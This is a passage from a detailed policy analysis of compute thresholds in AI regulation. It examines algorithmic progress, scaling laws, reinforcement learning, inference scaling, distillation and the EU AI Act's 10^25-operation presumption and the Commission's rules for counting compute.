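capability = k × log C + b

A method that raises b lifts the whole line by the same amount, which is equivalent to multiplying compute by a constant. A method that raises k makes the line steeper. If k rises by 10%, A is proportional to C^0.1 and grows by about 26% with every tenfold increase in compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) bases its main estimate of progress on changes in b alone but acknowledges that k may change instead.

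Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, fitted lines of this kind to real models. They collected test scores for 77 models from 21 families, where a family is a set of models that one developer trained in a similar way at different sizes. They reduced the scores to a few underlying measures. The first, a weighted average of all the test scores, captured nearly 80% of the variation. Within a family, compute explained more than 90% of the variation in this first measure. Many families have only three to five models, which makes this weaker evidence, but it still supports using compute to compare models made by the same recipe.

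Each family needed its own k and b. On this evidence, A differs between developers and varies with scale. It may also depend on the type of capability. The other measures that Ruan and colleagues found give more weight to reasoning and programming, and developers had trained some of the families mainly on code. Such a developer could be efficient at producing a model that programs well and inefficient at producing a general assistant, so A would depend on which of these capabilities the legislature was concerned about.

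### How fast a fixed threshold loosens

Most later work on the growth of A starts from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Ho and colleagues analysed hundreds of models. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023, or a factor of about 2.8 a year. In their main model, A depends only on the date. They also let the scaling law's exponents change over time, but found that this contributed very little.

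Newer estimates fall on both sides of that figure. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds a factor of about 1.6 a year with data and model size held constant. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates from experiments to get 2.1. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gets about 3 from the falling price of using open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, now guesses 10 in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. That guess covers better data and all stages of training. The highest estimate, about 60, comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracks the least compute any model has needed to reach each level of capability.

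The table applies these rates to the European threshold. The last column shows how many operations a run in December 2026 would need to match a typical mid-2024 run of 10^25 operations, if each rate held for the two and a half years between them.

| Estimate | Factor per year | Time until a tenth of the compute is enough | Equivalent of 10^25 in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6 | 4.9 years | 3.1 × 10^24 |
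| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | 3.1 years | 1.6 × 10^24 |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.8 | 2.2 years | 7 × 10^23 |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3 | 2.1 years | 6 × 10^23 |
| Epoch AI | 10 | 1 year | 3 × 10^22 |
| MIRI | 60 | 7 months | 4 × 10^20 |

At the highest rate, a single A100 running at a third of its peak speed could now match a 10^25-operation model from 2024 after about six weeks of training. That is hard to believe, so this rate probably describes short periods or particular levels of capability. The lowest rates exclude gains from better data, but a regulator has no reason to exclude them, because a model is equally capable whether its developer improved the algorithm or the training text. A factor of 3 to 10 a year seems the most sensible assumption for a threshold. On that assumption, the European threshold has loosened by a factor of at least 15 since 2024.

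One of Epoch AI's examples involves no extrapolation. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as the much older GPT-3 but does substantially better on MMLU. From this and similar models, Epoch AI infers progress of two- to fivefold a year.

All of these rates are uncertain. Epoch AI notes that the error bars of published estimates run from 1.1 to 300 a year. It also takes seriously Parker Whitfill's objection that the 2024 study treated every laboratory as equally efficient at any given time. If the laboratories with the largest runs also had the best methods, the study may have counted differences between laboratories as progress over time. The true growth rate could be up to nine times slower.

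To update the threshold, lawmakers would also have to decide what it is for. A threshold meant to keep covering models of a fixed capability would have to fall by a factor of three or more each year, while one meant to cover only the largest runs would have to rise about fourfold a year, in line with the growth in training compute that Heim and Koessler report. After two years, the two thresholds would differ by a factor of more than 100.

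### Gains that depend on scale

Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They trained small models with and without the main innovations of the period and measured how much compute each one saved. Most reduced compute by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate savings gave a 21.7-fold reduction, but the innovations together achieved only a 7.9-fold reduction because their effects partly overlapped. The compute that one improvement saves therefore depends on which others a developer already uses.

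They found the missing gains in two changes whose value grows with scale. The larger was the move from LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, to transformers, which nearly all current language models use. Transformers needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a modest loss and 29 times less to reach a better one. Extrapolated to the large runs of 2023, at about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, this advantage grows to a factor of 352. The second change, the improved split between model size and training text that DeepMind demonstrated with Chinchilla, multiplies the gain by 3.7, and everything else multiplies it by 2.6. The total is a factor of about 3,360, and on a logarithmic scale 88% of it comes from the two changes that depend on scale.

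The weak point of the 2023 estimate is that it extends the trend by about five orders of magnitude. The largest transformers in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and according to Epoch AI the LSTM runs took fewer than 10^17 operations. The experiments also left out data and covered methods only up to 2023. For sparse models, Gundlach and colleagues took a constant factor of two from earlier studies, far below the growing factor of seven or more that Tian and colleagues measured. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) argues that extra experts sometimes change only the constants of a scaling law, not its exponents, in which case the saving would be the same at every scale.

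Their most useful point for lawmakers is that the growth of A depends on the reference method. If developers keep training the same kind of sparse transformer with increasing compute, A grows by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM but stays at two relative to a dense transformer. By the time legislatures chose their thresholds in 2023 and 2024, developers had long since switched to transformers and knew about the better split. A rate of progress that includes those two changes is therefore a poor measure of how fast a threshold from 2023 has loosened since.

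If gains do depend on scale, small developers benefit less from new algorithms than the headline rates suggest. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10^16 operations, progress over the whole period may amount to only a factor of 20. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which better algorithms raise capability only as long as the developer has enough compute to exploit them. A compute threshold would then work very well as a first filter, because no model trained below it could exceed a fixed level of capability, however good the algorithm. DeepSeek-V3 is a reason not to rely on this, because its developer reduced the compute needed elevenfold at a scale just below the European threshold.

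### What compute explains across 809 models

The largest comparison across developers comes from Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They collected MMLU-Pro scores and training compute for 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025 and fitted a regression:

ln(y/(1 − y)) = constant + β × log C + period + developer + remainder

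In this equation, y is the model's score after a correction for guessing. The left side is the log-odds of y, so a one-point gain near 0% or 100% counts for more than a one-point gain near 50%. The period term measures progress shared by all developers, the developer term measures the effect of each company's own methods, and the remainder covers anything specific to one model. The estimate of β is 0.79, so ten times more compute typically raises a score from 50% to about 69%.

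Dividing any other term by β converts it into orders of magnitude of compute. The period term for the latest models is 0.69, and 10^(0.69/0.79) is about 7.5, so shared progress made compute 7.5 times as effective as in the first period. The factor had already reached 7.8 by the middle period, so the whole gain came by then. Because such progress comes in jumps, a threshold that fell on a smooth schedule would be too high at some times and too low at others.

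Differences between developers were larger. DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much from its compute as small developers did, and Microsoft got about 60 times as much. After allowing for the release period, models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th, even within one company.

Mertens and colleagues report that compute explained 32% of the variation in performance across all 809 models and 45% among major developers, but 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier. The frontier figure comes from breaking down the scores of the best models, Llama 2 70B in the first period and GPT-4.5 in the last. In their data, these two differ almost 5,000-fold in compute, so even a large difference in efficiency matters little. A threshold has to separate models that are much closer in compute. Between 3 × 10^24 and 3 × 10^25 operations, compute varies tenfold, and a 41-fold spread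 in efficiency can easily outweigh that.

The frontier figure also depends on an uncertain compute estimate. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4.5's compute, so the regression uses an outside estimate of 10^27.6, about forty times the American threshold. Mertens and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without such estimates, which made DeepSeek-V3 the best model of the last period. They put its compute at 10^25.8, which matches a calculation that counts all 671 billion parameters. On that basis, compute accounts for 1.5 of the 1.8 points of log-odds that separate DeepSeek-V3 from Llama 2 70B. Counting only the 37 billion parameters in use gives 10^24.5. At the same β, compute then accounts for 0.5 points, and its share falls from about 80% to about a quarter. The same correction would also raise the 2.3 figure for DeepSeek's efficiency.

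Away from the frontier, the least compute a major developer used to reach a corrected score of 15% fell fiftyfold, from 10^23.1 to 10^21.4 operations. With small developers included, it fell by a factor of almost 8,000. The fiftyfold figure overstates the progress, because the lower number is for Minitron 4B, which NVIDIA made by cutting down a larger model, and it leaves out the compute used to train that larger model.

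The earlier model of how often a threshold would miss assumed that one standard deviation was a factor of 3. The 41-fold spread between the 10th and 90th percentiles implies a factor of about 4.3, because those percentiles are 2.56 standard deviations apart on a bell curve and 41^(1/2.56) is about 4.3. With this larger spread, a model trained with a tenth of the threshold compute has about a 6% chance of matching a typical model at the threshold, up from 2%. On a mathematics test, where the spread was 186-fold, the chance is about 13%. Noise in the tests inflates these spreads, but they exclude differences between companies, which would widen them.

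### Whether efficient developers train smaller models

Lewbel's condition allows efficiency to vary as long as it is independent of the size of the run. Mertens and colleagues come close to testing this by comparing each developer's efficiency factor with the average size of its training runs relative to other models of the same period. Developers whose runs were ten times larger had factors 6.6 points lower, on a scale where the factors range from about 2 to 60. The estimate was too imprecise to be statistically significant, so the test doesn't reject independence, but with so few developers it was unlikely to detect anything except a very strong relationship.

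Errors in the compute figures could also by themselves make smaller runs look more efficient. If an analyst overstates a model's compute, the model looks both larger and less efficient than it is, because the same score seems to have required more operations. Counting all of DeepSeek-V3's parameters, for example, overstates its compute by a factor of 18. Some of the apparent link between small runs and efficiency may therefore come from such errors.

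Other evidence suggests the opposite relationship. Whitfill's objection matters only if efficiency and compute are linked across laboratories. The experiments on transformers imply that new methods help the largest runs most, and Mertens and colleagues looked for this effect by letting β change between periods. The slope was 25% steeper in the last period than in the first, but this estimate was also far from significant. If the difference were real, A would grow by almost 80% with every tenfold increase in compute.

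Both patterns have plausible explanations. A company has more to gain from saving operations when it has few chips, but having many chips lets it run more experiments.

Whether smaller runs tend to be more or less efficient matters a great deal for a threshold. If typical efficiency doubles with each tenfold cut in compute, a typical run at a tenth of the threshold is equivalent to one at a fifth. With a spread of 4.3, the chance that a run at that size matches a typical model at the threshold then rises from 6% to 13%. If efficiency halves instead, the chance falls to 2%.

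## Compute spent after or outside the main training run

When the European Union drafted its AI Act, pretraining accounted for 90 to 99% of a model's training compute, according to Epoch AI. A threshold on total training compute was therefore almost a threshold on pretraining. Since late 2024, developers have increasingly improved their models by spending compute on reinforcement learning after pretraining, on long reasoning each time someone uses a model, and on large models that produce training data for smaller ones.

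The usual legal method, which Biden's executive order also followed, adds pretraining and post-training compute together, so each reinforcement learning operation counts the same as a pretraining operation. Inference compute doesn't count, and the compute used to produce a larger model's outputs mostly doesn't either.

### Reinforcement learning

In early 2025, DeepSeek released R1-Zero, made by applying reinforcement learning to the pretrained version of DeepSeek-V3. The model's score on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from about 10% to 71%. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts the reinforcement learning at 3.75% of pretraining, measured in chip-hours, while Epoch AI puts it at a fifth of pretraining compute. Even the higher estimate raises the model's total only from 3.3 × 10^24 operations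 to 4.0 × 10^24. By the refitted Chinchilla formula, using the same operations for more pretraining would have cut the avoidable part of the loss by about 3%.

Reinforcement learning needs its own version of the rule of thumb. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) count ten operations per parameter for every token of an attempt: two to generate the token, six to learn from it, and two to run a frozen copy of the model that keeps the new version from drifting too far. Without the frozen copy, the total is eight. Some developers also train a separate reward model to score attempts. Epoch AI points out that existing compute metrics leave this out, although a company might generate millions of answers to train one.

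Khatri and colleagues ran the largest controlled study of how results grow with reinforcement learning, using more than 400,000 chip-hours. They kept the starting model and the training problems fixed and fitted a curve to the share of new mathematics problems that the model solved:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (M/C)^B)

R₀ is the share of problems the model solved before reinforcement learning, C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and A is the ceiling the model approaches. M is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. The longest run trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 chip-hours, and a curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second. With the published constants, the curve puts 93% of the possible gain in the first 50,000 chip-hours and about 5% in the next 50,000, but a legal count of compute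 would give both halves the same weight.

The ceiling depends on the starting model. With the same training method, the ceiling was 61% for the 8-billion-parameter model and 71% for Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which uses 17 billion parameters per token. Scout overtook the smaller model with a sixth as much reinforcement learning compute. The ceiling also depends on details of the method that the operation count can't reflect. In one experiment, calculating the model's last layer in 32-bit precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%.

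Operations in reinforcement learning also differ greatly in price, because some use much more chip time than others. In a typical run, Khatri and colleagues used 64 chips to generate attempts and 16 to train the model on them. Generating takes two operations per parameter and training takes six, so a generating operation used about twelve times as much chip time as a training operation, if the model trained on every attempt. An inspector who assumed that all 80 chips ran at the speed of the training chips would overestimate the total number of operations almost fourfold.

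### The exchange rate with pretraining

Shen and colleagues varied the starting model too, which would be very expensive with large language models, so they used chess. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on written-out analysis and rewarded them for solving puzzles. Across 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, the share of puzzles solved roughly followed

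share solved = f(L) + g(N, D) × log₁₀(C/C₀)

L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of pretraining tokens and C₀ a fixed reference amount. The function g is the gain from ten times more reinforcement learning. It rises with D and, more weakly, with N, so the same number of reinforcement learning operations improves a model more if it has had more pretraining. A language model with a billion parameters, trained mostly on mathematical text, showed the same pattern.

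Under the fitted law, the best share of a compute budget to give to reinforcement learning rises from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million. A plain count of operations works well for developers who are close to the best split. But these runs used around 10^20 operations, a hundred thousand times fewer than the European threshold, so the percentages may not hold for large models.

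Until recently, developers were far from such a split. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that most language models had used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. After new methods appeared around September 2024, tripling post-training compute was at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. Tripling the smaller amount takes a hundredth as many added operations, so each one was worth at least 100 added pretraining operations.

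To see how this exchange rate changes, suppose capability is log P + log R, where P is pretraining compute and R is reinforcement learning compute. One more operation of reinforcement learning is then worth P/R operations of pretraining, which is 100 when P is 100 times R and one when the two are equal. This is the same formula as the workshop's recipe for timber and steel, but with capability in logarithms. A run that puts 99% of its compute into pretraining is only as capable as an evenly split run with a fifth of the total compute. If the formula is weighted so that the best share for reinforcement learning is 25% instead of 50%, the same run is as capable as a run with the best split and 55% of the total compute.

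Returns seem to fall as post-training's share of compute rises. xAI reportedly used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining on Grok 4. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, puts the post-training at about 10^26 operations and judges that it didn't improve performance much. This amount of compute is at least 150 times what DeepSeek used for reinforcement learning on R1-Zero.

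The exchange rate also depends on how one measures success. Reinforcement learning made the chess models' first answer more likely to be right, but for the larger models it hardly changed the chance that at least one of sixteen answers was right. More pretraining often raised that chance more. The sixteen-answer measure may matter more for some kinds of misuse, because someone trying to break into a computer system, for example, can try many answers and keep the one that works.

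### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August. It hasn't published either model's training compute, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5, although it was better at many useful tasks, including coding and search. Earlier generations had each used about 100 times as much compute as the one before. On that trend, GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 operations for pretraining alone, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*.

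According to Epoch AI, better post-training lets a developer reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In its example, a developer who once needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training now needs $20 million and $2 million. Post-training spending stays the same, so the ninefold drop in total cost comes from a better method rather than more post-training compute. Epoch AI bases the tenfold figure on limited data and warns that it varies between benchmarks.

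OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments, more training problems and more time, while Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. If this account is right, OpenAI was short of time as well as compute, and it chose a mix of operations that it could finish by August. The composite commodity theorem requires a company to choose the best mix, and a company under competitive pressure may not do so.

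Epoch AI compared only the final training runs. It thinks OpenAI probably used more compute in total to develop GPT-5, including experiments, because the company's projected spending on research compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Experiments can make the final run more efficient, but they don't add to its operation count.

GPT-5 was not an isolated case. Most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including OpenAI's o3, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. The American threshold is roughly five times GPT-4's estimated compute, so by these estimates many of the best models of the period were below it.

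Epoch AI expected this to be temporary. Once post-training takes up a large part of the compute budget, tripling it nearly triples the total, so developers can't keep raising capability this way without using much more compute overall. Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5. If developers settle on similar mixes of pretraining and reinforcement learning, total training compute should again rank their models fairly well by capability.

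### Compute spent when the model is used

Reinforcement learning can also increase the compute a model uses after training, by teaching it to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, scored 77% on graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) when run at high effort, compared with 48% for GPT-4o. Epoch AI guesses that o1's additional training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. But o1 also writes a long chain of reasoning for each question, so part of the gain comes from the compute used to answer.

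The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the effect of inference compute by giving models different token budgets for the same tasks. On its cybersecurity tasks, success rose steadily with the budget. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only when they could use 10 million tokens or more, and some tasks took up to 50 million. The latest models scored higher with over 100 million. On a set of software engineering tasks, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI's study with the company Irregular, also concludes that evaluators need large budgets to measure what recent models can do.

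Capability on a task is therefore a function f(T, I), where T is training compute and I is the inference compute a user applies to that task. A training compute threshold restricts only T. The capability of a model trained with exactly 10^25 operations still varies with who uses it and how much inference compute they are willing to use. Training compute can be a sufficient statistic for capability only if everyone uses about the same amount of inference compute, which was roughly true of chatbots in 2023.

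*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) gives a rule of thumb that ten times more inference does as much as multiplying pretraining compute by 10^0.7, or about five. Capability then depends on T × I^0.7, where T is pretraining compute and I is inference compute. The table uses this rule to work out how much training compute a model needs to match one trained with 10^26 operations and run with the usual amount of inference.

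| Inference per task, relative to ordinary use | Training compute needed (operations) |
|---|---|
| 1× | 10^26 |
| 10× | 2.0 × 10^25 |
| 100× | 4.0 × 10^24 |
| 1,000× | 7.9 × 10^23 |
| 10,000× | 1.6 × 10^23 |

Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 operations that performs like a 10^27 model (the rule gives 6 × 10^26) when it gets 10,000 times as much inference compute. He concluded that inference scaling threatens to break the whole approach of regulating by training compute.

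Adding inference to the legal total wouldn't solve the problem. A model with 100 billion parameters performs about 2 × 10^18 operations to process 10 million tokens. If the model took 10^25 operations to train, including those tokens would raise the total by one part in five million. By Ord's rule, though, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens on a task helps as much as 4 × 10^25 extra operations of training, so each inference operation helps on that task as much as about 20 million training operations. The extra training would also help with every other task, so a company with hundreds of millions of demanding requests might prefer to train more, while an attacker with a single target would do better to use more inference.

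Ord's rule combines training and inference into one number, a product rather than a sum, but the developer controls only part of it. Ord objects that a threshold on both would regulate how people use a model rather than the model itself. He suggests that a law could cover models above 10^26 operations, and also models above a lower threshold, such as 10^24, if their post-training lets them benefit from a lot of inference. He concedes that this would be more complicated and less clear-cut.

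### The defenders' reply

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) answers Ord with data on models' benchmark scores and token use. The analysis comes from a fellowship at MIRI, which proposes an international agreement based on compute thresholds. The analysis finds that in every period since 2024, scores level off after a certain number of tokens, and that models with more training score higher at any inference budget.

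These data support Ord on the exchange rate. Models trained with about 10^24 operations needed 1.6 million tokens to reach 70% on the science questions, and those trained with about 10^25 needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla describes this as 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference for a tenfold saving in training, but the ratio is 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude. Using 1.2 instead of 1.4 would raise the exponent in Ord's rule from 0.7 to almost 0.9. Tokens also overstate the difference in compute, because a model trained with less compute is usually smaller and performs fewer operations per token. If it has a third of the parameters, as the compute-optimal formula implies, generating 14 times the tokens takes less than five times the operations.

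A regulator who fears a certain level of danger needs to know whether models below the threshold can reach that level. The regulator can't learn this from the finding that larger training runs do better at every budget, however large the advantage is. The size of the advantage is also uncertain, because Ruiloba Portilla groups models by training compute without separating old training methods from new ones.

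The threshold has a better defence if f(T, I) stops rising with I, because each level of training then has a highest capability that no amount of inference can exceed. A regulator using the threshold as a first filter could base it on that ceiling, just as U\* based it on the most efficient training. Ord accepts that such plateaus are the main limit on his argument. In his later report, he also notes that gains often stop after inference has grown by a few orders of magnitude, and says only that thresholds "may become less useful".

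However, on most of the benchmarks that Ruiloba Portilla examined, newer models could use more tokens before their scores plateaued. A threshold based on the 2024 plateaus would be too high for later models with the same training compute.

The value of inference also varies between tasks. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on the same day, and the larger model used nine times as much training compute. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, each additional token raised the larger model's score about five times as much as the smaller model's. The smaller model gained more per token on tau2-bench, which tests conversations that involve using software tools, so no single exponent fits both benchmarks.

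According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, all the models AISI tested on medical questions plateaued within the standard budget. Extra compute helped most when a model could check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. Training compute may therefore remain a reasonable guide to how well a model gives medical advice but become a poor guide to how well it hacks, and hacking is among the dangers lawmakers had in mind.

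### A teacher and its student

In distillation, a small model (the student) learns from the outputs of a larger one (the teacher). The teacher can supply a probability for every possible next token, whereas ordinary text shows only which token came next, so the student learns more from each token. Meta trained its smaller Llama 4 models this way, with a much larger model called Behemoth as the teacher.

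DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the performance of its teacher, Google's BERT, with 40% fewer parameters. Epoch AI reports that training DistilBERT took 3% of the compute used to train BERT. Including the teacher's training, the total was at least 103% of BERT's compute. Distillation therefore saves compute only if somebody needed the teacher anyway or trains enough students from it.

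Suppose a company trains a teacher model with a trillion parameters on 16.7 trillion tokens, which takes 10^26 operations. It then trains a student model with 20 billion parameters on 8.3 trillion tokens, which takes 10^24 operations. The teacher performs two operations per parameter to produce its probabilities for each of the student's tokens, for a total of 1.7 × 10^25 operations.

| What the count includes | Total for the student (operations) |
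|---|---|
| The student's training only | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| The student's training and the teacher's outputs | 1.8 × 10^25 |
| Both of these and the teacher's training | 1.2 × 10^26 |

The student's own training compute is below every general threshold in law. Adding the compute used to produce the teacher's outputs puts the total above the European threshold, and adding the teacher's training compute as well puts it above the American ones. Producing the outputs takes seventeen times as many operations as training the student because the teacher is fifty times larger. If the teacher supplied only a tenth of the student's training material, the total for training the student and producing the outputs would fall to 2.7 × 10^24 operations.

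Epoch AI finds that when one model is distilled from another, current policies typically count only the student model's training run. The European Union also counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, which Biden's order left out. The Center for Data Innovation notes that New York's law covered distilled models until the legislature removed that provision in March 2026.

Counting either none or all of the teacher's compute ranks the two models incorrectly. If none is counted, the student looks like an ordinary 10^24 model, although it is probably better. If all of it is counted, the student's total is higher than the teacher's, although a student is usually weaker than its teacher. The right figure for predicting capability is somewhere in between and depends on how much the student learned. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* cites a 2025 scaling law for dividing a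 budget between teacher and student, so researchers have begun to measure the relationship. But such a law applies to a developer who trains a teacher for one student.

### One teacher, many students

If the company uses the same saved outputs to train twenty students, it performs about 1.4 × 10^26 operations in total. Counting the teacher's full compute toward each student would bring the sum to 2.4 × 10^27, about seventeen times the actual amount.

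Statisticians face the same problem in national accounts. If a mill sells flour to a baker for £1 and the baker sells the bread for £3, adding up the sales gives £4, although the bread is worth only £3. Statisticians therefore count the value that each business adds, which is £1 at the mill (ignoring the wheat) and £2 at the bakery. Similarly, counting only a developer's own training run includes each operation once, so the sum over all models is correct.

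But a threshold applies to one model at a time, so double counting does no harm unless someone adds the models' totals together. The full £3 is a better guide to what the loaf is worth than the £2 added at the bakery. Double counting therefore isn't a good reason to leave out the teacher's compute.

The comparison with flour also fails because a teacher can serve any number of students without being used up. It is more like an oven, whose cost an accountant would spread over all the loaves it bakes to set their price. Spreading the teacher's compute over twenty students gives each a total of 6.8 × 10^24 operations, below the European threshold. But a student's total would then fall every time the company trained another student, so a model's legal status could depend on how many others its developer trained, even if the model itself hadn't changed.

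The teacher may also belong to another company. Microsoft trained phi-4 partly on text from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and Epoch AI estimates that generating the synthetic data took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining. Because OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4o's training compute, Microsoft would have had to estimate the largest part of any total that included it. Teachers may also have been trained on the output of earlier teachers, and a count that included them all would need a rule for where to stop.

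### Repeated rounds

Synthetic data can also come from a model of the same size that uses more compute on each answer. Ord describes how DeepMind did this with AlphaGo Zero, which plays the board game Go. The starting model suggested moves without searching ahead. DeepMind combined it with a program that searched many moves ahead, which made it play much better but more slowly, and had it play 25,000 games against itself this way. DeepMind then trained the model to predict the moves from those games without the search, and repeated the process with the improved model.

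A developer who did this with a language model could get very different totals depending on which operations are counted. If each of ten rounds takes 9 × 10^24 operations to generate answers and 10^24 to train on them, the last round of training takes 10^24 operations, all the training together takes 10^25, and the whole process takes 10^26. Nine-tenths of the compute here is inference, but unlike the inference a user pays for, it permanently changes the finished model.

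Ruiloba Portilla considers this a greater threat to thresholds than inference by users, although the data don't show whether companies run such loops. The cost of running a standard set of benchmarks fell at a median rate of 73-fold a year, so generating long chains of reasoning has become much cheaper. (Other ways of averaging the same data give rates from 27-fold to 32,000-fold.) Go has a definite winner, which makes it easy to tell good moves from bad. Developers can also check answers automatically in much of mathematics and programming, but the quality of an essay has to be judged by the model itself or another model, whose mistakes can pass into the next round.

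## The European Union's presumption at 10^25 operations

Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider (the company that puts the model on the European market) must then evaluate it, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure it against attack. The European Commission has had to decide which operations count. A developer that trains a language model on the model's own output in ten rounds could report 10^24, 10^25 or 10^26 operations, depending on that decision.

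The Act's legal test is whether a model has high-impact capabilities, defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Crossing 10^25 operations only shifts the burden of proof to the provider, who can argue that the model falls short of that standard. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

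Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria for designation. *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*, a note by the law firm Paul, Weiss, mentions the number of parameters, dataset size, compute, and input and output types. The annex also covers benchmark results and the number of users. The operation count multiplies model size by training text, but the annex partly undoes this aggregation by letting the Commission look at each separately.

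The Commission can also change the threshold by a delegated act, without the full legislative process. Article 51(3) lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so. Of the two, only better algorithms change what 10^25 operations can achieve. More efficient hardware makes operations cheaper, so more models cross the threshold.

### Errors that someone can correct

A fixed rule works only if its threshold separates the models that should be regulated from those that should not. A presumption can still work if it misclassifies some models, as long as somebody notices the mistakes and can correct them at a reasonable cost. This is a reason to set its threshold lower than a fixed rule's, since a provider covered by mistake can contest the classification. The European and American thresholds could therefore differ tenfold and still be meant to cover the same models.

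Rebuttal corrects the threshold's errors more dependably than designation does. A provider above the threshold knows its own model and saves money if its rebuttal succeeds. Designation depends on the Commission finding capable models below the threshold itself, because their providers have no reason to draw attention to them. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, for example, got similar scores but are on opposite sides of the threshold, so only a designation or a successful rebuttal could put them in the same category.

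The presumption is also hard to rebut. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell providers to estimate their total training compute before pretraining starts, and to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that it will exceed 10^25 operations. Providers submit their arguments against the presumption with this notification. There may be no model to test at that point, so they may have to rely on forecasts from smaller runs. The duties continue while the Commission considers the case. Safety measures don't count as grounds for an exemption, because the Commission considers the underlying risk to be still present.

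The Commission also considers how far a model's compute exceeds the threshold. This puts inefficient runs at a disadvantage, although they have the best case for rebuttal. If a provider used 5 × 10^25 operations to train a small model on far more text than is optimal, the total would count against the provider, even though the model would be much less capable than that total implies.

The Commission interprets "most advanced" as a standard that rises over time, but the threshold stays fixed. When the EU adopted the Act in June 2024, the largest training run on Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 was Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at an estimated 5 × 10^25 operations, five times the threshold. Grok-3, released eight months later, used an estimated 4.6 × 10^26, 46 times the threshold.

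Under the earlier model of errors, with its 4.3-fold spread in efficiency, a model trained with exactly 10^25 operations had about a 13% chance of matching a typical model of Gemini 1.0 Ultra's size, but only about a 0.4% chance of matching one of Grok-3's. By the Act's own definition, the threshold therefore now misses fewer models and catches more that don't belong. For a regulator worried about a fixed level of danger, it misses more models and wrongly catches fewer, because better algorithms keep making models below the threshold more capable.

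### What the Commission counts

The Commission's guidelines don't bind providers, but it bases its enforcement on them. They generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including pretraining, fine-tuning and anything else that directly updates the parameters. Every operation has the same weight, whatever its number format. The experiments support this well for 8-bit and 16-bit pretraining. Equal weights for pretraining and reinforcement learning are harder to defend, because their relative value depends on how much of each is used.

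Providers can exclude from the total any operations that only repeat a calculation to save memory. Training software often discards intermediate values and recomputes them later, which can add about a third to the operations without changing the model. Excluding these repeats keeps the total independent of how much memory the chips have, and so protects separability with respect to hardware, where the condition comes closest to holding.

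If a model trains on synthetic data that isn't public, the provider must count the compute used to generate that data, including rejected samples. A developer who generates 100 answers and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100. Under this rule, the developer with ten rounds of training would have a total of 10^26 operations, which is above the threshold.

But providers don't have to count the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because the Commission says such data may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. That reasoning suits text collected from the internet better than a developer's own output. As the exemption is worded, the same developer could publish the generated answers and reduce its total to 10^25, which doesn't exceed the threshold. Two identical models could then have different legal status because only one developer published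 its data.

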